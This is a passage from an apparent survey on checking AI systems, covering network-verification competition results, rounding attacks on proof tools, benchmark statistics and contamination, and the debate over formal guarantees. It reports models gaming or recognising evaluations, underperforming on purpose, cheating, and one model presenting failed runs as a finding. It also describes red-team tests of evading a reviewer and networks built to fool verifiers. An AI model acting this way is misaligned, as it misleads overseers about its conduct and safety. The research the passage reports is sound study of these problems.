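The error total overstates the problem. Agate's developer, David Shriver, introduced a bug shortly before the deadline that made the tool's counterexamples incorrect, and he has since fixed it. Users can easily catch an incorrect counterexample by running the network on it, but a false "proved" gives them no reason to check again. The table counts both kinds of error together, so it does not show how many proofs were false.

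NeuralSAT had only five wrong answers in 2025. Ladner and colleagues do not explain the rise. The reports for both years list the same version of its code, so changes to the competition's file format or checks may have caused it.

The organisers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. For one set, Edoardo Manino generated 100 logic problems, 50 with a solution and 50 without, so the correct answer to each is known. He then turned them into networks, using a construction like the one in the proof that verification is NP-complete.

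The set with planted counterexamples builds on *SoundnessBench* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a collection that exposed bugs in leading tools. In the 2026 version, α,β-CROWN, whose own team had proposed the set, found 45 counterexamples and gave one wrong answer. PyRAT found only seven, but it left the other difficult cases undecided and made no errors.

Outside these two sets, a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. Vibecheck gave 1,947 proofs with no known error, but most of them concern properties with no known counterexample, so a mistake in those would have gone unnoticed. Cases where a counterexample existed but Vibecheck failed to find it are a better test. The published counts imply at least 22 such cases, and Vibecheck reported a proof in none of them. This is encouraging for software written largely by an AI agent, but 22 cases are too few to support a strong claim.

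The results of two other tools show how much the scoring relies on accepting answers without checking them. ACT reported proving all 200 properties of the vision transformers and got full marks, while the next best tool proved 123. The proposers had already removed the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" could have earned the same score as ACT. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but its errors on other sets are a reason for caution.

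SobolBox samples many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and reports "proved" if it finds no violation, without constructing a proof. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still gave it full points for 204 of them. On one set of problems about aircraft taxiing, it tied for first place with tools that had constructed proofs.

### Very small violations

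Because of rounding, a counterexample very close to the limit may be valid on one machine but not on another. The organisers found such cases in 2025, so they published two sets of results. They counted 62 wrong answers when they required an exact violation, and 495 when they also accepted counterexamples that missed the limit by up to one millionth. The total rose because each newly accepted counterexample could turn a rival's "proved" into an error. SobolBox's count rose from 55 to 437, and PyRAT's from zero to two. The winner had no wrong answers under either rule.

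In earlier years, the organisers had allowed a small tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers about the same property and both be right. For example, if a property says that *y* never exceeds 1.5 and the true maximum is 1.4999999, the property is true, but with a tolerance of one millionth it has a "counterexample".

Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample's input must satisfy the input conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed software versions. If the output violates the property exactly, the tool that found the counterexample gets 10 points and any tool that answered "proved" loses 150. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still gets 10 points, but tools that answered "proved" lose nothing.

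This is a sensible compromise for a competition, but contradictory answers can still both earn points. That seems to have happened in a smaller, separate track with 50 properties about adaptive cruise control. The winner earned points on all 50, for 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each earned points for 17 counterexamples, so each must have been credited with a counterexample to at least one property the winner was credited with proving. An engineer should treat such a property as unproved, because a safety margin smaller than the computer's rounding error can't be relied on.

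### How a proved property can be false in the product

Rounding can also make a much larger difference. Ordinary "single-precision" arithmetic keeps 24 binary digits of a number, so it can't represent 2²⁴ + 1, which is 16,777,217, and rounds it to 2²⁴. Suppose part of a network computes

*y* = 1 − ((2²⁴ + *x*) − 2²⁴).

In exact arithmetic, the two large numbers cancel and *y* = 1 − *x*, so *y* = 0 when *x* = 1. In single precision, rounding removes the added 1, so the bracket comes to 0 and *y* = 1. A proof that *y* ≤ 0.5 at *x* = 1 would therefore hold for the formula but not for the program that runs in single precision. A tool that used double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, would miss the error because it would also compute *y* = 0.

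*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes two earlier attacks that exploited rounding. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard's attack works when the proof tool and the product use different precision, as in this example. Dániel Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding in the proof tool's own mixed-integer solver, which could lead the tool to a false conclusion even about the network as mathematically defined.

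Careful tools guard against errors of the second kind by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász and colleagues proved that this is still not enough to guarantee the result for the deployed network. The order of additions can change a sum. In double precision, rounding down, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor may add numbers in an order that the tool did not consider, and the order may change from one run to the next. The researchers built networks that detect such features of the machine and switch their answers, and every tool they tested failed to detect the danger.

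These networks were designed to deceive, but in an ordinary trained network, rounding usually changes the output very little, so it can invalidate a proof mainly when the property holds by a narrow margin. The attack is a more serious concern for a company that buys a network from a supplier it does not fully trust.

One remedy is for the tool to use exactly the same arithmetic as the product, including the order of additions. Another is to use fixed-point arithmetic, in which engineers can bound the rounding error. Researchers can also verify the program that runs the network instead of a formula that represents the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of C code, each with a known answer, for testing tools that verify such programs. They range from single activation functions to whole networks.

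### Proofs that another program can check

A tool could also supply its proof in a form that a second, much simpler program can check. In the earlier example of a network that computes *y* = |*x*| for *x* between −1 and 1, a tool has to show that *y* cannot reach 1.5. When *x* is positive or zero, it can list three statements:

*x* ≤ 1, *y* − *x* ≤ 0, −*y* ≤ −1.5.

Adding the three statements gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible, so no counterexample exists in this case. A similar sum covers negative *x*. According to a theorem called Farkas' lemma, whenever a list of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction like this one.

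Finding the right cases and weights may take hours, but checking them requires only simple arithmetic, which a program can do in exact fractions. The checker also has to confirm that the cases cover every allowed input. The user has to trust only the checker, regardless of how the first tool found the proof or whether a person or an AI agent wrote that tool. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues also proved their checker sound, using Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving facts about them.

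The competition's organisers hope to require a checkable proof for every "proved" answer in the long term. Until then, such an answer is only as reliable as the tool that gave it. The survey's phrase "irrefutable evidence" fits only a proof that a sound checker has accepted, and even then only for the network in the file. The proof would not cover rounding in the product or mistakes in converting the trained network to the file format. An engineer can reduce these risks by running a second tool that uses different methods and by testing the installed product on inputs where the property only just holds.

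## Tests of general-purpose models and agents

A road-sign classifier has one job, but a language model answers questions, writes programs, and can work as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools. Proof tools can't yet handle models this large, so nearly all the evidence about language models comes from testing.

### Testing without a specified function

Testers have to choose which tasks to sample, and the ranking of models depends on their choice. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. They left out government and real estate because they wanted to test work for which the most capable models would be worth their price. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, but a government department choosing a model would learn little from that result.

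The Foretellix CTO Blog, by an engineer who helped invent coverage-driven testing of computer chips, proposes laying out the possible requests in a grid before choosing any to test. Each cell combines, for example, a kind of operation, the kind of person requesting it and the reaction expected of the model. With 20 operations, five kinds of requester and four reactions, the grid has 400 cells, and testers record every untried cell as a remaining risk. The idea rests on an analogy with chips and self-driving cars, but the cells are meaningful to users, unlike a count of activated neurons.

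A test also has to bring out what the model can do, which evaluators call elicitation. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, but also because the instructions were unclear, a tool was missing or the testers stopped it too early. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research group Epoch AI runs one programming test, reports a major upgrade in February 2026 to the tools, software environment and limits on text. Scores rose significantly when Epoch retested models. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do something. This matters most when a developer wants to show that a model can't help with, say, a cyberattack.

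Red teams search for failures instead of sampling typical requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test on computer tasks chosen to provoke misconduct, in which Astra caused fewer harmful outcomes than the other leading models. OpenAI gave all the models the same general-purpose tools and switched off the extra protections in its own products, so the test compared the models themselves. In another test, Astra could finish a task only by getting around an automatic reviewer that had refused permission. OpenAI had deliberately made this possible, but Astra never tried. Both results are encouraging, but neither gives a failure rate for ordinary use.

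Grading is difficult too, because an open-ended request has many acceptable answers. If the output is a program, testers can run it. For a research plan or a chart, they can write a list of requirements and have experts check each one, which is slow and expensive. Grading with another language model is much cheaper, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models preferred their own output to better human work.

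### One evaluation, step by step

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 faults that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects and that programmers later fixed. OpenAI selected them in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, with three software engineers reviewing each one. Epoch AI leaves out 16 that do not run reliably on its machines. For each of the other 484, the evaluation has four steps:

1. Epoch AI sets up a sealed copy of the project as it was before the repair, with no internet access. It deletes the project's later history, which contains the human solution.
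2. The model receives a description of the fault, a set of tools and a limit on how much text it may process. The instructions tell it not to change the project's tests.
3. The model takes one action at a time, such as running a command or editing a file, and sees the result. After each turn it gets a reminder of how much of its allowance is left.
4. When the model has finished, a program runs two groups of tests on the changed code. One group failed before the repair and should now pass, and the other passed before and should still pass. The model has not seen these tests, and it must pass them all.

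The score is the share of problems solved. Suppose a model solves 387 of the 484, or 80%. If the problems are a random sample of similar problems, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* problems is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.8 × 0.2/484) ≈ 1.8 percentage points.

The 95% margin is about twice that, so the result is 80% ± 3.6 points. A reader comparing two models by their scores alone has to combine both errors, which gives a margin of about five points on the difference.

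A paired comparison does better, because both models attempted the same problems. Only the problems that one model solved and the other did not can separate them. Let *b* be the number that only model A solved and *c* the number that only model B solved. The difference in scores is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.

With *b* = 40 and *c* = 20, model A leads by 4.1 points, with a margin of error of 3.1. The separate scores would have left it unclear whether A was better, but the paired comparison shows that it probably is.

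These margins are still too narrow if problems from the same project resemble each other, since a model that handles one project well will tend to solve many of its problems. With 12 projects of about 40 problems each, even a correlation of 0.05 between problems from the same project widens the first margin from 3.6 points to about 6. Running every problem several times averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited number of problems and projects.

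Error bars also don't account for mistakes in the tests, answers the model has memorised or poor elicitation.

### How a benchmark wears out

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

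The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details of one solution. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description did not cover. One description covered a single fault, but the original programmer had fixed three, and the tests checked all three.

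The 59.4% doesn't apply to the rest of the collection, because OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed to solve. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of all 500, which is higher than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

The other problem was contamination, which means test material appearing in a model's training data. The projects and their repairs are public, and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the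 best score had risen in the previous six months. This shows that contamination was large enough to matter, but not that the improvement came from memory, since older models may have solved some of the same problems.

To test whether other developers' models were affected, OpenAI used an automated red team. GPT-5 received each problem with its solution and had 15 turns to get a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to reveal the details, changing its approach along the way. A second model judged how much had come from memory, and a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer itself. All three models recalled details of some problems. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the repair, including the line numbers.

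OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same search found fewer and milder cases. Its tasks are also public, so it may become less useful in the same way. Private tasks are safer from contamination, but outsiders can't inspect them for badly written tests. People found many of the flaws in SWE-bench by inspecting its tasks.

Tests can also be too lenient. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of research on AI and programming, reports that project maintainers rejected half of the repairs that had passed SWE-bench's tests because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. A benchmark can therefore underrate a model on some problems and overrate it on others, and these errors may not cancel out.

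### Benchmark scores and real work

Epoch AI has compared benchmark results with the quality of work its own staff would accept. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye tested six models on five kinds of task from the organisation's normal work, such as designing graphics and planning research (*We tried to automate Epoch*). They graded the output against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work.

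Some of the failures would be hard to catch automatically. While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An automatic check that the experiment had run and a report existed would have passed.

Hong tested newer models in November, and none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The index had matched the test results more closely for the previous pair, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which tied at 65% on Epoch's own work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives them index scores of 166 and 164, respectively. Those overall scores don't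 reflect Fable 5.1's lead on software engineering, where it scored 167 to GPT-6 Astra's 164.

The 17-point gap comes from a small set of tasks at one organisation, so it isn't a general measure of which model is better. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their 206 tasks but called it bad at software engineering. The gap is better evidence that two models with nearly the same index score can differ greatly on a particular employer's work. An employer choosing between them would benefit from testing both on its own tasks.

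Comparing Epoch's grades over time also requires care because the set of tasks changes. Hong, Burnham and Bye removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. Each such removal makes the remaining set harder, so the average grade may stay the same even if models have improved.

The writer Ramez Naam found a much larger gap between benchmarks and company work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He used the index to estimate how long a task each model should complete with 80% success. The estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks that models completed at that rate inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The ratios do not measure one consistent error, because the benchmark figures are extrapolations and company tasks are messier than test problems. They are still far too large for a benchmark-based task length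 to predict what an agent will do at work.

Auditors also have to ask whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. In their 2026 audit proposal, Brundage and colleagues make protecting this "construct validity" one of the auditors' duties.

### Do models recognise tests?

The statistical bounds on failure rates assume that tests resemble real use. With language models, this assumption can fail in a new way, because the model may be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. An early sign came in 2024, when Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus, while searching a long text for an odd sentence, had remarked that someone might have put the sentence there as a test.

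Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use in 2025. They asked nine leading models to sort 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources into evaluations and real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

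*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) improved on this design. The researchers collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each one, such as whether the conversation came from a benchmark or a live product. A transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test. A question that works well with one model can be nearly useless with another, so the researchers used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best questions for each model.

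The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

These figures may partly reflect how the transcripts were chosen. Many of the evaluation transcripts were short questions and answers, while the real ones skewed towards coding sessions, so a model could do fairly well by telling the two formats apart. The style of the transcripts also affected the scores. Every model rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model had produced a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores.

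Even the wording of the question can change the answer. When asked the purpose of transcripts from one programming benchmark, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that it was to measure performance. When asked where the same transcripts came from, it nearly always gave the answer that indicated a test. This makes it hard to say in general that a model "knows" it is being tested.

Other researchers looked inside the models instead of asking them. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to separate test prompts from real ones in a model with 70 billion parameters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for all six models it covers, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025),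 in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, found that the signal grows with model size along a regular curve. However, a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

### When recognition changes behaviour

Models sometimes comment on being tested without being prompted. In 2025 the safety organisation Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs of a test for scheming. Li and colleagues report that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, citing the system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model.

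Researchers can check whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by strengthening or suppressing the internal signals linked to that awareness and watching what the model does. This gives better evidence than the model's remarks about being tested, which don't show this effect on their own. Li and colleagues cite two such studies from 2025, along with Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7. In all of them, changing these signals shifted behaviour that matters for safety. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from the same month, a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Counting remarks therefore gives only a minimum estimate of how often models recognise tests.

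A model that recognises a test may behave well because it expects to be checked, or badly because it has concluded that actions in a simulation have no consequences. In a test of ability, it may deliberately do badly, or cheat by exploiting the fact that the task is a test. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates leading models, reported in August 2026 that agents under evaluation had tried to learn how they were being scored.

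A small calculation shows how much damage this can do to the bound for a clean record. Suppose a model misbehaves on a share *q* of the requests it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, the failure rate that testers see is only (1 − *r*)*q*. After *n* tests without a failure, they can conclude with 95% confidence that

*q* ≤ 3/((1 − *r*)*n*).

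With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is one in 1,000 if the model recognises none of them as tests, but only one in 100 if it recognises 90%. If it recognises every test, clean results provide no evidence about real use, however many there are. In practice nobody knows *r*, because how well a model sorts transcripts when asked does not show what share of tests it recognises while working. Red-team results have the same weakness. GPT-6 Astra's refusal to get around the reviewer is good evidence about real work only if Astra did not think the task was a test, or would have behaved the same way whether or not it thought so.

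Evaluators have several partial remedies. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a recognition score next to every safety result, so that readers can discount results from tests that are easy to spot. To make tests look more like real use, researchers at OpenAI have taken real conversations, removed the model's last reply and had the model under test write a new one. But Li and colleagues found that replacing even the last nine messages did not remove traces of the model that wrote the original. They suggest starting with conversations from the same family as the model under test.

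Developers with access to a model's internal activity can also suppress the signals of awareness during a test and see whether behaviour gets worse. Outside evaluators usually can't do this with commercial models, though they can sometimes read the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning during its evaluation. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it exposed many cases of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI a checklist of questions about whether anything made the results misleading, which helps only if the company answers accurately.

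Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simple tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. None of these methods replaces checking how a model behaves on real requests after release.

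### Why abilities are getting harder to measure

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed human experts on a set of tasks and ran AI models on the same set. A model's 50% time horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This is easier to interpret than a percentage on a benchmark, but measuring it requires tasks long enough that the model often fails. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less.

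Benchmarks with longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two experts on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of their time, which could easily cost more than a million dollars. Even then, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher doubted that METR could make enough new software tasks of a similar kind to keep up through 2026.

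Changing the tasks also changes the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR revised its task set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. This raises the implied growth in a year from roughly tenfold to about seventeenfold. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and said the revision showed how important it is to define which tasks the measure should represent.

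By November 2026, METR had added much longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that the human times for the added tasks are estimates. The 27-hour figure is therefore less certain than the early figures, which METR based on measured human times.

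Developers can train models intensively on problems that a program can mark, so progress on these problems may not carry over to work that needs judgement. METR therefore included some tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well.

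On such tasks, performance is measured by expert opinion. Experts are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree. As models improve, fewer people will be able to judge their best work. Using other models as graders would save money, but the philosophical arguments and models' preference for their own output suggest that they aren't yet reliable enough to grade alone.

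## The dispute over proof for general-purpose AI

A language model that recognises a test can pass it and still misbehave in use. Some researchers conclude that testing can never show that a powerful AI system is safe enough, and that its developers should have to supply a mathematical guarantee. Others doubt that anyone can give a meaningful guarantee about a system that talks to people and acts in the physical world. The two sides often mean different kinds of proof, and the evidence is much better for some kinds than for others.

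### The guaranteed-safe proposal

The fullest case for proof is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who helped to develop the proof tool Reluplex. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

- The *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
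- The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The *verifier* supplies a proof, or a reliable limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

A robustness proof relates a network's inputs to its outputs. With a world model, engineers can try to prove claims about outcomes, such as that a robot's movements will not injure anyone.

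The guarantee can be weaker than a proof of zero risk. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ordinary tests reach levels 1 to 3, and fuzzing reaches levels 4 and 5. The researchers want at least level 8, where the verifier can report how much of the system's behaviour it has not yet covered.

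Advocates of formal proof give several reasons why they think testing is inadequate. Red teams miss serious faults. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a trigger in a model that is cryptographically hard to find, and an attacker may search for faults more skilfully than the testers did. Test results may not hold under distribution shift, when the inputs a system receives in use differ from those it was tested on. A system may also behave well only when it detects a test.

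One of their examples makes testing look stronger than it is. They say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The test supports that conclusion with only about 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is about three failures per million miles.

Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for theory but weaker evidence for proof, because bridge engineers also rely on materials tests and generous safety margins. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise recommend a mixture of methods, using cheap tests now and adding stronger guarantees as they become feasible.

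### A worked example

Suppose an AI system controls the water level in a tank. The level *x* must stay between 1 and 9 metres, which is the safety specification. Each minute the AI chooses an inflow *u* that raises the level by up to 2 metres, while customers draw off an amount *d* that lowers it by between 0.5 and 1 metre. The world model is

*x*′ = *x* + *u* − *d*, with 0.5 ≤ *d* ≤ 1.

The verifier doesn't know what customers will draw, so it checks both extremes. The new level must not exceed 9 if they draw 0.5, or fall below 1 if they draw 1. The inflow is therefore safe if

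2 − *x* ≤ *u* ≤ 9.5 − *x*.

If the level is 8.8 metres and the AI proposes an inflow of 1, a simple gatekeeper program rejects it, because the highest safe inflow at that level is 0.7, and substitutes an inflow of 0. Engineers also have to show that the gatekeeper always has a safe choice. At a level of 1 metre, any inflow from 1 to 2 is safe, and at 9 metres, any inflow from 0 to 0.5 is safe. Every level in between also has a safe inflow, so a tank whose level starts within the limits stays within them indefinitely.

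This proof doesn't depend on how the AI works, so it holds for a controller of any size and remains valid after retraining, which is a great advantage in ongoing validation. The proof doesn't show that the AI runs the tank well, since the gatekeeper would also accept a controller that wasted energy.

The guarantee can still fail if the world model is wrong. Suppose a valve jams and customers draw nothing. At 8.8 metres the gatekeeper accepts an inflow of 0.7, and the level rises to 9.5, even though the proof is correct. Engineers can allow for this by letting *d* fall to 0, which lowers the limit on the inflow to 9 − *x*. They can't allow for a burst pipe that drains 3 metres a minute, because no inflow could replace the water fast enough, so no controller would meet the specification. They have to leave bursts out of the model and estimate how often they happen.

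Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the world model is wrong in any one step with a probability of at most ε, the system will meet the specification for *n* steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With one decision a minute and an ε of one in a million, the guarantee is 99.9% for a day but only 59% for a year. This is one reason they suggest approving a system for a limited period, then checking it again. They also recommend a runtime monitor that checks for signs that the model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup controller.

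Engineers also have to establish ε by observation. By the bound for a clean record, showing with 95% confidence that ε is below one in a million takes about 3 million minutes without a mismatch, or nearly six years. This is still testing, but it tests the engineers' model of the tank rather than the AI. They can reuse some of this evidence when they replace the AI, but the new AI may push the tank into conditions that the old one avoided, where nobody has checked the model.

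### Can a world model be accurate enough?

Most of what people fear from AI is hard to describe in equations. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the onboard software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software. Similarly, no manufacturer sells a self-driving car with a proof that it won't crash.

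Biological systems are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, among other applications, an AI that verifies whether a genetic sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson replied that predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body, with its roughly 36 trillion cells, perhaps for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. For a chatbot that might spread misinformation, it isn't even clear whose minds the model should include. Dickson expected better AI to help with proofs but much less with modelling the world or measuring its current state.

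Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replied that critics had misunderstood it. Engineers would design systems so that the important properties were provable, rather than try to prove any property of any system. For example, a DNA synthesiser could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an approved authority, and erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it. A proof would then have to cover only the cryptography and the device.

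This is a good answer for the synthesiser, but the proof shows only that nobody can bypass the approving authority. People there still have to decide which sequences are harmless, which is the hard biological question.

Omohundro also used the example of bridges. He argued that engineers have precise rules for building them and could write these rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so that anyone could check a design against them. Another participant objected that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand, and that a designer who wanted a collapse could probably cause one while following every rule. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful AI adversaries, and saw this as a reason for more detailed models. He also accepted that nobody can prevent physical failures altogether and that it is only possible to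 limit their probability.

The same discussion produced a distinction between proving that a program is secure and proving that it is harmless. Programmers can prove that no input will make their own code overwrite memory. To prove that their program will never trigger an unknown fault in someone else's database, they would need a model of every system it might contact. Much of the worry about AI agents is about harmlessness, which is much harder to prove.

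Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. I find no good reply to this in the critics' arguments, though explicit assumptions can still be false.

Their other answer is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker because a proof has to cover every outcome in advance, whereas a plan needs only one route that works, and the planner can correct mistakes along the way.

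### Does proof only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), made a related criticism from an engineer's point of view. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing Python programs, and Dalrymple and colleagues thank him in their paper. He supports using formal verification alongside other methods but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

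One of his objections is that a model with even a few billion parameters is far too large for proof tools. This is true, but it doesn't affect a gatekeeper like the one on the water tank, which checks what the AI proposes, not its parameters.

He also argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer engineers to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. The reply about explicit assumptions applies here too. Moving the problem is worth the effort for the tank, since engineers understand water better than they understand neural networks. A proof about a chatbot's effect on public opinion would add little, because they understand neither public opinion nor neural networks.

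Some advocates of proof suggest using AI mainly to write verified software instead of deploying generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours such software but says it is no substitute for AI safety work. Hand-written or verified programs will not match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so companies will keep using machine learning. Anyone can also turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. A supporter of gatekeepers could reply that the agent's actions would still have to pass the gatekeeper's check, but this holds only where somebody has installed a gatekeeper and nobody can avoid it.

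Sifakis takes the more radical position that engineers can validate neural networks only by testing. He argues that verification requires a model of the system's whole behaviour. Engineers could in principle derive one from a network, since they know what each neuron computes, but the non-linear functions and complex structure make this infeasible. They can therefore only observe the network from outside, with the limits that Dijkstra described.

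This is wrong as a general statement. Katz and colleagues had already proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks in 2017, and the winning tool in the 2026 competition proved nearly 2,000 properties. These tools can prove a property by bounding the network's outputs, without needing an understandable model of it. But his conclusion is still close to the truth for the largest language models.

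Sifakis and the supporters of proof also agree that engineers can write the success criteria for driving, such as avoiding collisions, in logic. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying the whole vehicle in this way because nobody can define "recognises a pedestrian" in a formula. The two sides disagree about whether a proof about the vehicle is possible when one of its parts is a network that nobody can specify.

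### Proofs about a language model

The most ambitious goal is to prove something about the language model itself. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a tool treating the model as a black box may have to try every possible text to prove that none produces a bad answer. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of *V* tokens allows about *Vⁿ* texts of length *n*. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of just 20 tokens.

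A tool that looks inside the model can do better, but only if someone describes the set of texts compactly, for example with a grammar. Developers can also train a model so that no small change to its input can cause a large change in its output, but according to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, this reduces the model's ability too much and gives only very small guarantees.

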